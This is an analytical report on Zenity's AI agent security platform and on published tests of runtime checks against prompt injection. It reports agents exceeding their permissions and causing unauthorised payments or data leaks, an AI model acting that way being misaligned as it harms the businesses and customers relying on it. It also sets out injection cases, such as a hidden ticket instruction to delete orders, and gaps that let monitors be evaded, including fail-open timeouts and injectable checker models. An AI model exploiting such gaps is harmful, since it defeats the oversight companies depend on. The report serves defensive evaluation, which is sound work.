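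The Alliance collected 445 responses online in September and November 2025 from IT and security professionals. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, but people chose whether to answer this survey, and those who had had trouble with agents may have been more likely to do so. The press release gives the figure as 47% of respondents, while the summary in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) gives it as 47% of organisations, which is the same only if no two respondents worked for the same organisation.

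Neither text defines an incident, so one respondent might have counted the theft of customer data, another an injection that a filter blocked, and a third the purchasing agent that asked for a quote. The figure could also be too low. Only 16% of respondents were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents, and 44% had little or no confidence, so some who reported no incident may have missed one.

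In response to a separate survey question, 53% of respondents said that agents occasionally or sometimes exceeded their intended permissions, and 8% said that agents never did. Kliger says in the press release that such violations are "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". He seems to have counted everyone who did not answer "never", even though violations that happen occasionally are hardly routine.

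Five days after that press release, another Alliance survey found that 65% of respondents had at least one agent-related incident in the past year. Token Security sponsored the survey, which had 418 responses, according to Salivio (2026), in *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds*. The 18-point gap is too large to be chance in samples of this size, so the surveys must have differed in their questions, respondents or timing. Any of these could also change the 47% figure substantially.

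So the 47% is fair evidence that many security staff have dealt with some kind of problem with an agent, but it doesn't show how many companies have lost money or data. Zenity nevertheless says on its website that nearly half of organisations "have already felt the consequences", and recommends the report to security chiefs who want to "make the case internally for dedicated AI agent security investment".

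The second survey also asked what companies do when an agent exceeds its scope. The most common answer, from 38% of respondents, was that a person has to approve the action. Another 24% said their company requires a record of the action, and only 11% said their company blocks it automatically, the Cloud Security Alliance reports.

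## How Zenity finds agents and checks what they do

Zenity's software finds a company's agents, records what each one can reach and flags permissions that look too broad. The company then sets rules, and the software checks agents' actions against those rules in real time. Most public information about these steps comes from Zenity's own manuals and product pages. Microsoft has also documented its side of the connection between Copilot Studio agents and an outside checker, so Zenity is not the only source for that check.

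### Finding the agents

Zenity can automatically map the agents in a corporate network, Deutscher writes. An administrator must first give Zenity an API key or a username and password for each platform, and scanning starts once the connection works, according to Zenity's *Platform User Guide*. For ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT for large organisations, the administrator has to email OpenAI's support team to ask for a key that can read and delete data, Zenity explains. Zenity can then list the custom GPTs that employees have built, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and files.

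By December 2025 Zenity had documented such connections for the agent platforms of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, for Salesforce and ServiceNow, and for several low-code tools. In very large companies, a full scan could take days, so a new agent might run for most of a week before the security team learned of it. In January 2026 Zenity switched to following the change records that platforms supply, which it says in its release notes cut the delay from hours to minutes (Zenity, 2026).

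For agents on employees' computers, Zenity has an ordinary monitoring program that a company installs on each device. It looks for AI tools that employees have started using without approval. Zenity calls the program the Endpoint Agent, though it is not an AI agent. Cursor's *Zenity* describes a separate plug-in that reports the tool connections set up in the Cursor code editor each time a session starts, after removing any passwords.

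Zenity finds agents only where somebody has connected or installed it. The device program runs on Windows and macOS but not on Linux, which many programmers use. An engineer could also write a short script on a cloud server that calls a language model directly and gives it tools, without using any platform Zenity scans. A company cannot tell from the dashboard's count of discovered agents how many Zenity has missed.

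### A record for each agent

Once Zenity finds an agent, it builds a profile covering the agent's platform, creator, permissions, accounts and behaviour, according to Zenity's *Predicting Agent Risk Isn't the Same As Proving It*. It takes the account details from the customer's directory, such as Microsoft's Entra ID or Okta. A security analyst who opens the profile can see who built the agent, who uses it, which data it is connected to and which rules it breaks.

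A common problem is that an agent may keep running after the employee who built it leaves, with nobody responsible for it. Zenity flags these agents so that a manager can reassign or delete them. Since January 2026, the record has also included connections between Copilot Studio agents. Such a connection could, for example, let a support agent that cannot issue refunds hand a request to a finance agent that can.

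Until January, Zenity counted a group as one user when it judged whether too many people had access to something, so an agent shared with a group of 5,000 employees could look as if it had a single user. Zenity now counts the people in each group, and it replaced seven rules because the old results had been so inaccurate.

The user guide also describes a score for how important a resource is to the business, based on the kind of system it connects to, how long it has existed, how many people use it and how sensitive its data is. A resource scores high if more than two of these attributes are high, medium if more than two are medium, and low in every other case. Read literally, this rule gives a new agent with two users a low score even if it can reach the payment system and handles sensitive data, because only two of its attributes are high. A security team that reviews agents in order of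 their scores could therefore leave that one until last. Zenity says it is still revising the score.

### Correcting permissions in advance

Posture management means finding and correcting risky settings before anything goes wrong. Zenity compares each agent's settings with a long list of rules. Its release notes include rules for agents that have a password in their instructions, accept chats from people who have not logged in, or change Salesforce records without a user's approval. Customers can change a rule's severity, switch it off, or exempt a particular agent from it.

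Deutscher gives the example of an agent that only needs to read a database but can also modify it. Suppose the shop's ticket agent looks up orders through a login that can also change and delete them, because whoever set up the agent reused an existing login.

Zenity can flag the extra permission, but the closest rules in its release notes detect only part of the problem. One, for ServiceNow, flags an agent that can write data without supervision but doesn't determine whether the agent needs to. Many agents do, so someone at the shop has to know that this one doesn't, unless Zenity works that out from the agent's purpose.

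The repair usually involves a person too. Zenity's user guide lists four one-click actions for a data connection on Microsoft's Power Platform: delete the connection, stop the automations that use it, email its builder, or add an owner. None of these makes a login with write access read-only. The shop could have Zenity email the agent's builder, who would ask the database administrator for a read-only login.

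Zenity can automate the follow-up with what it calls a playbook. In one example from the guide, the software emails the builder, sends a reminder after seven days, and deletes the connection after another seven if nobody has fixed it. The agent keeps its write access during those two weeks. Deleting the connection would also stop it from reading orders, so the shop might prefer to keep sending reminders.

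Once the administrator has made the login read-only, the database refuses every delete command from the agent, regardless of what the agent has read or how Zenity has assessed it. The six cyber agencies recommend this inexpensive fix. Zenity finds the places that need it, which is valuable in a company with thousands of agents.

Zenity's evidence that customers act on its findings comes from the customers it quotes. Zenity's *The Runtime Boundary for Autonomous AI* reports that an unnamed technology company among the 20 largest in the United States fixed 90% of its existing vulnerabilities within four months, with two full-time employees. The figure is plausible, but we have only Zenity's word for it. Zenity does not say whether exempted cases count as fixed, and the figure does not measure how many attacks the company avoided.

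Some risks can't be removed this way. Zenity also looks for complete attack paths, in which an agent reads something from a stranger, then reads sensitive data, and then sends something out. It gives each path a risk score from 0 to 100 and says it has validated that an attacker could use it, though its product page does not explain how it validates this. The shop's ticket agent creates such a path even with a read-only login, because its job requires all three steps.

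### Turning a sentence into a rule

Zenity sells a rule engine called Boundaries for risks like that, which checks agents' actions as they happen. A security team can start from a ready-made rule or describe in plain language what an agent must not do. An AI assistant then drafts a rule for the team to review and edit, and the software warns them if it duplicates or contradicts an existing one.

Suppose the shop types, "Don't let the ticket agent send customer data outside the company." The assistant might produce a rule that blocks email to any address outside the shop's domain. That rule would do what the shop typed, but it would also block every reply to customers, since they are outside the company. The shop actually wants the agent to send a customer's data only to that customer. A rule for that has to compare the recipient's address with the one on the order, and the shop has to decide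 what should happen when a customer writes from a new address.

In *Why Every AI Agent Needs a Runtime Boundary*, an article on Zenity's website, Wise advises running each new rule in a detection-only mode first, where the software records what the rule would have blocked but lets everything through. The shop would probably discover its mistake within an hour. A rule that is too loose is harder to notice, because the software logs only actions that match the rule, so an attack it misses leaves no entry.

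Wise also describes rules that two unnamed Zenity customers already use. A global financial firm blocks any agent message that names a confidential project, and it stops agents whose registered human owner no longer has an active account. An asset manager blocks tool calls to particular outside websites. Each rule only checks a name, an account status or a web address, so the software doesn't have to judge what an agent is trying to do. The rules are easy to understand and hard to dispute, which may be why regulated firms like them. But an employee who used a nickname for the confidential project would get past the rule against naming it.

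### The check before a tool call

Copilot Studio lets a company connect an outside security product to its agents. Whenever an agent is about to use a tool, Copilot Studio sends that product a request over the internet and waits for an answer. The product can be Zenity's, one that the company has built for itself, or Microsoft's own Defender, whose use for this purpose Microsoft (2026) describes. According to the developer page from Microsoft, the request can include:

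- the user's message and the recent conversation
- the results of tools the agent has already used
- the agent's explanation of why it chose this tool
- the tool's name and description, and the values the agent wants to give it
- the identity of the agent, of the user and of whatever started the agent

In Microsoft's example, a user asks an agent to email a customer, John Doe. The agent looks up his address and prepares the email, but adds an address at "evil.com" as a blind copy. Its stated reason, that the user wants to notify the customer, is true but omits the second recipient, so a security product that relied on it would have allowed the email. The product in the example instructs Copilot Studio to block the email because of the address in the blind-copy field.

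Each security company decides how its product reaches an answer. CrowdStrike, a large security company, uses the same connection for a competing product. That product checks only the tool's name and the values, and ignores the conversation and the rest of the context, according to CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*. This is enough to catch the blind copy, but probably not an email that gives one customer's address to another. Zenity says in *Inline Prevention*, the part of its manual on blocking, that it analyses all the context it receives.

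The security product can only allow or block the tool call, with an optional reason. It can't return a corrected call, such as one without the blind copy. Zenity said in its August announcement that its platform can also modify an action, but it can't do so through this connection, and Zenity mentions only allowing and blocking in its manual for Copilot Studio. After a block, the agent stops work and tells the user that the message is blocked, according to Microsoft's set-up page, so a person may have to finish the job.

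If Zenity doesn't answer within one second, Copilot Studio runs the tool as if Zenity had allowed it. An outage at Zenity would therefore leave every connected agent working without the check, probably without anyone noticing at first. On the set-up page, administrators can choose a stricter setting that blocks the request after an error or a late answer, but a note further down the same page says without qualification that the agent goes ahead after a second. The note probably describes the default, but a bank would be wise to test it. The stricter setting would also stop all the bank's agents whenever Zenity went down.

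The check has gaps even when it works. Copilot Studio skips it for "classic" agents, an older type that gives the model less freedom to choose tools. These agents are more predictable, so this gap is probably small. A larger gap is that the check covers tool calls but not ordinary conversation. If an agent looks up a record and then types the contents into the chat, that reply is not a tool call. Zenity says it can inspect a tool's results in Copilot Studio before they reach the user. However, Microsoft's developer page describes a check only before each tool call, with earlier results attached to the next request, so Zenity would not receive the results of an agent's last call.

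Suppose the builder ignored the first reminder, and the agent still has a login that can delete orders from the shop's database. A stranger sends in a ticket with a hidden instruction to delete every order from the past month, and the agent prepares a delete command. Copilot Studio sends Zenity the ticket, the earlier lookups and the command. Zenity's manual says it can block destructive operations triggered by outside content at this point. If Zenity answers "block" in time, the shop keeps its orders, but if the answer takes two seconds, the default setting lets the agent delete them.

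The shop would need the same protection even if nobody had attacked it. Zenity's *An Agent Doesn't Need to Be Hacked to Delete Your Database* cites an incident at PocketOS in which an agent with too many permissions made the wrong decision on its own. The shop could also write a simple rule that this agent may never send a delete command, regardless of who wanted the deletion or why.

Zenity has offered a ready-made rule for destructive queries in Copilot Studio since November 2025. But the rule's title refers to queries that an agent has "executed", so it may only raise an alarm after the query has run. A quick alarm is still useful when a support agent reads a file it shouldn't have, but when an agent deletes orders, the shop mainly learns that it needs to restore them from backups.

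### Where else Zenity can block an action

On a programmer's computer, Zenity relies on hooks, which are set points at which a coding agent runs an outside program. According to Elastic, which makes search and security software, Cursor sends the program a description of what is happening, and for some events the program's answer decides whether the action goes ahead. Zenity's device program uses hooks before and after each tool call and when the user submits a prompt. It works similarly with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but an administrator has to add the hooks by hand if a programmer runs Claude Code inside Windows Subsystem for Linux.

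The table shows what Zenity's manuals and release notes support for six platforms.

| Platform | How Zenity connects | What the documentation covers |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio | A request before each tool call | Blocking tool calls |
| Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's service for custom agents | A connection built into the platform | Blocking prompts and responses |
| Cursor | Hooks on the employee's computer | Blocking during coding work |
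| Claude Code | Hooks on the employee's computer | Blocking is "coming soon" in one manual, while another already explains how to install the hooks |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | A key that can read and delete data | Listing agents and detecting suspicious activity |
| Salesforce Agentforce | Access to agents' settings | Listing agents and finding risky settings |

Zenity claims much more on its product page than the manuals do. It says that a rule written once is "already enforced" on Copilot, ChatGPT Enterprise, Agentforce, Amazon's Bedrock, coding agents and a company's own agents. The manuals may be out of date, since Zenity has been adding platforms quickly. But for ChatGPT Enterprise, Agentforce and Bedrock, only Zenity's own statement supports the claim that it can stop an action beforehand. A key that can read and delete is well suited to finding a problem and cleaning up after it, but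 neither permission suggests that Zenity can stop an agent before it acts.

According to Otto, F5's chief product officer, Kunal Anand, wrote that Zenity on its own "can enforce to the extent of its integrations". The manuals support his claim.

A company that uses four platforms may therefore get four levels of protection from the same rule. The rule might stop an action on one platform but only send an alert on another. A security team that sees just one rule in one window could easily forget the difference.

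### What investigators get

When an agent breaks a rule, Zenity logs each step of the reasoning that led to the violation, along with the application and the user session that started the agent, according to Deutscher. Since October 2025 it has grouped its alerts by conversation, so an investigator can see the agent's activity in order with the detected risks beside it. Customers can also send the alerts to the systems where their security teams already collect logs, such as Splunk and Microsoft Sentinel.

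Wise recommends that every decision, including a decision to allow an action, leave a record of the agent, the action, the rule that applied and the context. After a successful attack, the records of allowed actions matter most, because the check let the attack through. Microsoft says Copilot Studio keeps its own log of every exchange with the outside checker. A company using Copilot Studio therefore does not have to depend on Zenity's records, and an investigator can compare the two.

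Such a log would help the shop tell the agent's refunds from the clerk's, which the payment system cannot do. It would show that the agent issued a refund, which ticket it had just read and what it had looked up. Investigators should treat the logged reasoning with more caution, because the model wrote it about its own choice and it can seem innocent when the action is not, as in Microsoft's blind-copy example. They should start with the tool calls and what the agent read before them.

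### Fixed rules and judgements of intent

In its August announcement, Zenity said that its platform "deterministically allows, modifies or blocks an action" by "understanding an agent's intent". It is hard to see how a decision that depends on understanding intent can be deterministic.

A deterministic check always gives the same answer for the same input. For example, a rule that blocks email to a list of forbidden domains will block it however a ticket is worded. But judging whether an action serves an agent's purpose requires interpretation. Software that interprets free text generally uses a language model, which can misread the text.

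Zenity's documentation describes some checks that use fixed rules and others that use a language model. In November 2025, Zenity contrasted its "deterministic, rule-based enforcement" with guardrails based on probabilities. Two months later, according to its release notes, it introduced a large set of detections that use a language model to analyse "intent, context, and semantics". Some of these replaced older rules that had looked for similar behaviour without AI.

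| Part of the product | How Zenity describes it |
|---|---|
| Lists of allowed domains and senders | Comparison with a list that the customer supplies |
| Risk scores for attack paths | Fixed, with the same input always giving the same score |
| Detections of injection, data theft and destructive actions from January 2026 | Based on a language model |
| Drafting rules from plain language | Done by an AI assistant, with review by the customer |
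| Working out what an agent is for | No method given |

The switch to a language model made sense. An older rule looked for messages that explicitly told an agent to list its tools, so an attacker could presumably avoid it by asking less directly. A language model is more likely to recognise indirect requests, but its output is harder to predict.

Zenity released all of the new detections as previews. Its user guide warns that preview rules may produce more false alarms and advises customers not to act on them immediately. Playbooks ignore them by default. The release notes for February and March 2026 do not announce that any had left preview, though they may well have done so by August. At the start of the year, Zenity did not yet recommend automatic action based on the part of the product that analysed intent.

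The word "deterministic" is accurate if it describes only the last step, in which ordinary code blocks the action every time the language model concludes that an agent is stealing data. This is useful because nothing the agent writes can override the block. But the protection is only as reliable as the model's conclusion, and a customer who reads "deterministically" will probably expect more than that.

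An article from O'Reilly, a technology publisher, argues that a check on an agent's actions must be ordinary code, because asking a second language model whether something looks dangerous reintroduces the original weakness "one layer down". This could happen with Copilot Studio, whose request to Zenity can include the same ticket that misled the agent. If Zenity gives that text to a language model, an instruction hidden in it can target that model too. Misleading two models with different jobs is harder than misleading one, but still possible.

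The fixed rules O'Reilly prefers also have weaknesses. A $500 limit on refunds stops a $5,000 refund but allows a fraudulent $400 one. A fixed rule can also be wrong in the same way every time. In November 2025 Zenity corrected a rule for exposed passwords in Microsoft 365 Copilot because the rule also matched images stored as text. But people can find such a mistake in a fixed rule, fix it and know that it will stay fixed.

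Amazon and Google separate the two kinds of check in their own products. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says it lets customers describe a rule in plain language, then converts it into Cedar, a formal language for permissions, and enforces it outside the agent's code. Google Cloud lists identity-based access control separately from a "semantic governance policy", which compares a proposed action with what the user wanted. Customers can tell from these descriptions which protection is a hard limit and which is a judgement, but Zenity's August sentence does not make this clear.

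Zenity also uses "intent" in two senses. According to SiliconANGLE's *Israeli startup Zenity bags $125M in funding* (2026), the platform works out each agent's business purpose and then monitors the agent against it. But in Zenity's *AI Detection and Response*, intent-based detection means analysing tool calls, memory and data access to identify malicious behaviour. The detections from January 2026 fit the second sense, because they look for snooping, disguised text, attempts to bypass safety rules and other signs of an attacker. A ticket agent that refunds every complaint to close more tickets shows none of those signs. To catch it, Zenity would have to compare the refunds with what the shop wanted from the agent.

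That comparison depends on somebody having said what the agent is for. A refund issued without checking the tracking record arguably fits instructions to "help customers and resolve complaints quickly", but it clearly doesn't fit instructions to refund parcels that the carrier has confirmed as lost. With instructions that precise, though, the shop hardly needs software that assesses intent, because it can write a fixed rule that blocks refunds unless the tracking record shows a loss. Assessing intent is most useful between these two cases, when the purpose is clear to a person but nobody has written down every condition, which is also when a model is most likely to get things wrong.

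With rules that cover several steps of an agent's behaviour, Zenity can do a lot without judging the agent's purpose. By its own count, about a third of its ready-made rules are of this kind. In its standard example, an agent read sensitive data three steps ago and is now sending something out of the company, so Zenity stops it. Ordinary code could do this by keeping a record of what the agent has read. It would have caught Comet sending out a password from the vault, if it had access to both steps. But the shop's ticket agent also reads customers' orders and then sends emails all day. The shop needs an exception for emails to the customer who placed the order, and most of the protection depends on how well somebody writes that exception.

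### What Zenity has to see

To judge each tool call in Copilot Studio in context, Zenity receives the recent conversation and the results of earlier tool calls. A company that installs Zenity to stop data from leaking therefore sends it much of that data. For the ticket agent, this means names, addresses and orders. In a hospital, it could include a patient's records.

Microsoft warns customers that an outside provider may handle data under different policies and may process or store it outside their region. Zenity's manual lists two addresses for the Copilot Studio check, one in the European Union and one in the United States, and its device program offers the same two regions. Unless Zenity makes separate arrangements, a bank in Seoul or Tokyo would have to send its agents' conversations abroad for checking, and the round trip would use up part of the one second allowed for an answer.

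Zenity also needs considerable power over its customers' systems. It can delete apps and connections, change who has access, and read and delete data in ChatGPT Enterprise. According to its user guide, everything available on screen is also available to other programs through its API. Someone who stole an administrator's key to Zenity could look up a company's weakest agents and perhaps switch off the rules that protect them. Zenity has taken some precautions: it has logged its users' changes since September 2025, and since February 2026 it has let customers limit each employee to particular platforms and tasks. Customers should still treat Zenity like any other program with broad access, and give it permission to delete things only where they intend to use that permission.

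## How well checks on agents work in tests

There appears to be no published independent test of Zenity's product, though industry analysts have praised the company. According to Zenity, the research firm Gartner named it "the Company to Beat" in an April 2026 report on AI agent governance, and reports by two smaller analyst firms, Latio and SACR, highlight its broad platform coverage. These are opinions about the product's design and market position. The passages Zenity quotes don't include how many attacks the software stops or how often it blocks legitimate work.

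Other developers have tested checks that, like Zenity's, examine an agent's tool calls before they run. Zenity's software may do better or worse, but the results of those tests give a buyer some idea of what to expect.

### Three measures

The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks in a test that achieve the attacker's aim, such as getting another customer's address out of the shop's ticket agent. The rate depends heavily on how many times the attacker can try. A single very strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, worked 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would have worked about 99% of the time, so some of the test's scenarios were evidently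 much harder to break than others.

The false positive rate is the share of legitimate actions that a check wrongly flags or blocks. A low attack success rate means little unless the false positive rate is also known, because a check could stop every attack by blocking all actions, including legitimate ones such as refunds.

Loss of useful work is the drop in the share of legitimate tasks that an agent finishes once the check is on. It can be larger than the false positive rate, because one wrong block can ruin a long task, or smaller, because the agent may find another permitted way to finish. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a check designed to reduce this loss. Besides passing or blocking a tool call, it can send the call back with a correction, such as a note that the customer number is missing, and the agent tries again. Zenity's connection to Copilot Studio can only pass or block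 a call.

### Defences tested on simulated office work

Researchers at ETH Zurich released AgentDojo in 2024, and developers still use it to test defences. It gives an agent ordinary tasks, such as booking a trip or paying a bill, and hides injections in the material the agent reads. It has 97 tasks, according to VentureBeat. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) notes that AgentDojo tests each defence on the same tasks with and without attacks. A developer can therefore see how many attacks a defence stops and how much it reduces the useful work an agent does.

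Meta's LlamaFirewall, from 2025, includes a check much like the one Zenity describes as understanding intent. A second language model evaluates whether the agent's reasoning and actions still serve the user's goal.

*Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) tested a newer defence, Tool-Guard, on AgentDojo. Tool-Guard checks whether each proposed action fits the task and whether it looks suspicious. The table compares it with two simpler defences on AgentDojo's travel tasks. One repeats the user's request to the model as it works, and the other removes tools that the task doesn't seem to need. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

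| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the request | 75% before, 65% after | 30% before, 20% after | 60% before, 75% after |
| Removing unneeded tools | 70% before, 75% after | 15% before, 70% after | 90% before, 10% after |
| Tool-Guard | 65% before, 65% after | 20% before, 55% after | 85% before, 0% after |

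Tool-Guard stopped every attack and did not reduce the useful work done when there was no attack. Removing tools did almost as well, which supports the six cyber agencies' advice to give agents less power. But removing tools couldn't stop the shop's ticket agent from leaking an address, because the agent needs both of the tools involved.

The numbers are rough. The "before" figures are all attack success rates for GPT-4o with no defence, yet they range from 60% to 90%. All the scores are multiples of five, so each probably comes from about 20 cases. Even if none of 20 attacks succeeded, the true success rate could be as high as about 14%. The result for repeating the request may also be partly chance, but it gives no reason to rely on that defence.

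### Defences built on fixed rules

CaMeL, which researchers led by Google DeepMind published in 2025, restricts where data can go instead of trying to recognise malicious text. It uses two language models. One receives only the trusted request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads untrusted material, such as emails, and extracts facts the plan needs, but can't call tools. Ordinary code runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks whether that data may go where the plan would send it.

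The shop could use this design by treating its own standing instructions as the trusted request. The plan would be to take the order number from the ticket, check the tracking record, pay or refuse the refund, and write to the address on the order. A hidden request for another customer's address couldn't add a step to the plan. An attacker could still make the second model report a false order number, so the shop would need a rule that the ticket's sender must match the order. The agent would also be less flexible, since it could deal with a parcel sent to an old address only if the plan already covered that case.

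Microsoft has developed a related approach called FIDES, which uses rules on the flow of information to block injections deterministically, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Neither design relies on a model noticing that a text is malicious, but somebody still has to decide which data may go where.

Fixed rules can also catch an agent's own mistakes. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested tool-call rules that its developers had verified with Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The rules stopped 411 calls because the agent was acting in the wrong order, mostly before it had confirmed who the customer was or read the record it was about to use. A similar rule could stop an agent from refunding a parcel before checking the tracking record. Of the 411 stopped calls, 164 broke only the two strictest rules. The count doesn't show how many of the stopped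 calls would have done harm.

### What false alarms do to the agent's work

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured false alarms more directly, in agents that act in physical surroundings, such as household robots. Llama Guard, a safety filter from Meta, raised false alarms in 2.68% of cases when it screened what the agent perceived, but in 18.39% when it screened what the agent planned to do. The exact figures may not carry over to office software, but any product that checks actions could have a similar problem.

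The agent completed 61.87% of safe tasks with no guardrail but only 45.15% with EMBGuard, a filter that had a false positive rate of 26.76% when screening plans. Giving EMBGuard the camera image as well as the text lowered that rate to 18.12% and raised completion to 50.67%, but EMBGuard also let more attacks through.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study in which formal monitors caught most attacks on agents but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. Because a run contains many actions, the monitors may have rarely been wrong about any single action. If each run had 50 independent actions, a false positive rate of 0.7% per action would be enough to flag 29.3% of harmless runs.

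### Why most alerts can be wrong

Nearly everything an office agent does is legitimate, so even a small false positive rate can produce more false alerts than real ones. Suppose a share p of actions is malicious, a check detects a share d of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the legitimate ones. The share of alerts that are real is then:

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose one action in 10,000 is malicious (p = 0.0001), and a check catches 95% of malicious actions (d = 0.95) but also flags 0.1% of legitimate ones (f = 0.001). Out of a million actions, 100 are malicious, and the check flags 95 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 legitimate actions, so only about 9% of its roughly 1,095 alerts are real.

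Reducing false positives would raise this share far more than improving detection would. Even if the check caught all 100 malicious actions, the share would still be about 9%. The table varies f and keeps p and d the same. Its last column gives the share of 50-step tasks in which the check would wrongly block at least one action, or 1 − (1 − f)^50. All the figures are illustrative and do not describe any real product.

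| False positive rate | False alerts per million actions | Share of alerts that are real | 50-step tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% | 39% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9% | 5% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 49% | 0.5% |

Whether it is acceptable for only 9% of alerts to be real depends mostly on how many actions the agents take. If the shop's agent took 10,000 actions a day, an employee would get about 11 alerts, one of them real, and could look at each one. A bank whose agents took a million actions a day would get more than 1,000 alerts, and its staff would soon start closing them unread. The share of real alerts would rise during an attack, to about 90% if one action in 100 were malicious.

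A mistaken block does more harm than a mistaken alert because it stops work before anyone has reviewed the action. In the table's middle row, the check allows 99.9% of legitimate actions but still interrupts one long task in 20. The calculation treats errors as independent, but real errors tend to cluster. A check that wrongly blocks one kind of refund will probably block it every time, so most tasks would run without trouble while a few customers never got their money. Fewer than 5% of long tasks would then be interrupted, and the cause would be easier to find and fix.

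A buyer should therefore ask Zenity for its false positive rate per action, measured on the buyer's own agents. Zenity recommends detection-only mode for new rules, and that mode is a good way to measure this rate.

### How well the newest models resist injection

Models themselves have become much harder to hijack. In early 2026 the security firm Gray Swan published the results of a public competition in which people attacked AI agents through material the agents read. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model was vulnerable to some of them. The accompanying paper (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and US government institutes that test AI.

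Gray Swan then built a benchmark from about 1,800 of the attacks that worked on many models. It has 37 scenarios, covering coding, tool use and control of a computer's screen. The table shows how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. The figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which also gives the Gemini result, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's safety report on a model, published with it.

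| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts | Extra protection against injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Off |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Off |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | Off |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | Safeguards on |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Not known |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | Not stated |

The comparison between companies is only approximate because the safeguards differed and OpenAI's test used six more attacks. The comparison within each company is more reliable and shows rapid progress. OpenAI's own tests also show rapid progress. Indirect attacks, which arrive through emails, web pages or files, succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A month later, they succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra.

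The table is based on two system cards from early September, and companies can already choose newer models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

The benchmark's fixed attacks also become a weaker test over time. When Anthropic released Opus 5, the attack success rate against it was 2.0% within 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By September the rate was 4.8%, after the reported results had added nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed more often than fixed tests suggest, so good scores can create what a speaker in *Current State of AI Agent Security* calls "a false sense of security".

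Anthropic's card includes a harsher test, in which Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1, 56.87% of attempts succeeded. Switching on Anthropic's probes, which inspect each tool's output for hidden instructions, cut that to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5, the probes cut the success rate from 90.93% to 18.21%, with at least one success in every scenario.

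Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, since a real attacker can't practise on the target and risks discovery with each attempt. The test also provides little evidence about Fable 5.1 itself, because Anthropic's software hands requests that look like hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8, and did so in about 64% of cases. All the successful attacks were on Opus 4.8, with none among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly.

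### Whether a better model makes an outside check unnecessary

An injection that the model ignores produces no malicious action, so a model that ignores more injections leaves less for an outside check to catch. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts among a million legitimate actions, and each success leads to one malicious action. If 27% succeed, a check with the same 95% detection rate and 0.1% false positive rate catches about 26 malicious actions and raises about 1,000 false alerts. If only 1% succeed, it catches about one and raises just as many false alerts, so the share of alerts that are real falls from 2.5% to 0.1%. This suggests that companies selling such checks have to make them more precise as models improve just to keep them as useful.

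Companies still have good reasons to keep a check. A company that picks a robust model does not always get that model's answers, as Anthropic's coding test showed. Other companies may choose a cheaper model or rent software whose vendor chooses the model. Anthropic reports that attacks on most leading models from other developers had success rates of 24% to 53% within 15 attempts. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, and its attacks have worked on leading models from every provider.

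More capable models do not always resist attacks better. *LEANGUARD* compared small models and found that direct attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time on one with 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 74.4% of the time on one with 9 billion, presumably because the larger model was better at carrying out what the attacker wanted. The gains in the newest models seem to come from training specifically against injection, which some developers do better than others.

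Resistance to injection also doesn't stop an employee from misusing an agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test. But in the company's tests of coding and computer-use agents, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model evaluated.

Agents can also overstep without a malicious request. OpenAI placed its models in realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, where every task had a safe solution. Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 3.4% of cases, against 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker model. Telling the models when to ask for the user's approval cut Astra's rate to 3.0% and Sol's to 8.0%. Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, while its rate of data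 leaks stayed at about 4.5%. OpenAI designed the test to provoke mistakes, so everyday rates should be lower. But a company whose agents make thousands of payments would want something besides the model to check those payments.

The case for checking agents' actions is therefore getting weaker for prompt injection, but it holds up better for agents' own mistakes. That fits Zenity's emphasis on actions, but it doesn't show whether a company should buy the check from Zenity or use one that comes with the agent.

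### Several layers and their cost

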